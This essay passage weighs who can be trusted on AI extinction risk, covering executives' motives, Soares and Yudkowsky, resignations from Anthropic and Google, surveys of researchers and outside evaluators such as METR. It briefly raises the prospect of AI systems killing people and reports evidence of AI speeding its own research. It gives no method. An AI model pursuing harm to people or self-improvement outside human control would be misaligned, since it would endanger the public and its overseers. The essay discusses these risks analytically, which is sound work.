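The calculation with 1,000 products supports Soares and Yudkowsky, since an entirely cynical warning leaves the chance of danger unchanged. But if motives make an executive's warnings worthless, people who share their fears shouldn't cite Altman and Amodei as reluctant witnesses either, at least without showing that the two men lose by speaking. Soares and Yudkowsky can accept this more easily than most, because their case does not depend on what executives say.

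Their advice to examine the arguments directly is harder to follow. Most readers cannot judge whether engineers could make a superhuman system safe, and specialists who can follow the technical details still disagree enormously. A reader in that position has to rely partly on other people's judgement, so those people's motives matter again.

Some critics reply that the warnings come with no evidence worth examining. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that Jacob Coxon gave little detail when resigning from Anthropic and that Hubinger offered a round number. Jones calls this "criti-hype", promoting a technology through exaggerated self-criticism. He also says there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. A month later, METR found that AI was probably the main reason Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. This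 is some evidence of movement toward recursive self-improvement, though humans were still running the research.

Jones also lists confident predictions that failed. In 2004 Bill Gates said that spam would be gone within two years, and Musk once said that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. Mark Zuckerberg expected people to work and shop in the Metaverse, his company's virtual world. These were promises of success rather than warnings, but they give listeners a reason to doubt what technology executives say about the future power of their products, and a forecast of extinction depends on such power. They are an equally good reason to doubt executives who promise to keep that power under control.

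### Witnesses with nothing to sell

Soares and Yudkowsky also point to people, themselves included, who gave the warning without owning an AI company. They say they were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before the present companies existed, told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI was foolish, and advised Amodei against building ever larger models. A wish to sell those models cannot explain such warnings. But the two men now have a book to promote and reputations that depend on the danger being real, so they have something to lose by changing their minds.

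Other speakers gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues say he left mainly to be free to criticise the company. He was 75, so he probably sacrificed less future income than a younger researcher would. Coxon, who was 28, left Anthropic a few weeks before it published its plans to sell shares. Resigning is not always a complete financial sacrifice, because someone who keeps shares in the company still gains if their price rises.

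Giving up a salary is good evidence that a person believes the warning, but weaker evidence that the warning is right. If 1% of a company's 5,000 employees would come to expect disaster whatever the facts were, that alone could produce 50 sincere resignations. Employees who think the work is safe do not resign to say so, and reporters would not write about them if they did. The public therefore hears from an unusually worried sample of insiders.

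Companies can also keep worried employees quiet. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint to the American securities regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If the allegation is true, the silence of other employees is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who would never resign or write an essay. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Amodei's range is 10% to 25%, so someone who took the researchers as a neutral standard could say that his estimate is two to five times too high. But the survey is older than every model now on sale, and some of the researchers worked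 for companies that develop AI.

A more recent panel was more worried, although it considered less extreme disasters. Saeri and colleagues report that 272 specialists in AI risk gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial crisis could qualify without killing anyone. People who choose to study AI risk were also probably more worried than others to begin with, and their funding depends partly on the subject seeming important.

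People with no professional stake in AI are easier to find, but they usually know less about it. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was perhaps a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone, and called that optimistic. She had nothing to sell, but she was a lawyer who had presumably formed her view by listening to specialists, some of them from the companies. Treating her estimate and theirs as independent evidence would count some of the same opinions twice.

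Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models or internal data come closest to combining knowledge with independence. METR and the AI Security Institute have both had such access, and the public can give their findings more weight than a company's warnings or the doubts of people without access. So far they can measure hacking ability and the speed of research, but neither has a test that could show whether a future system would try to kill people or whether it would succeed.
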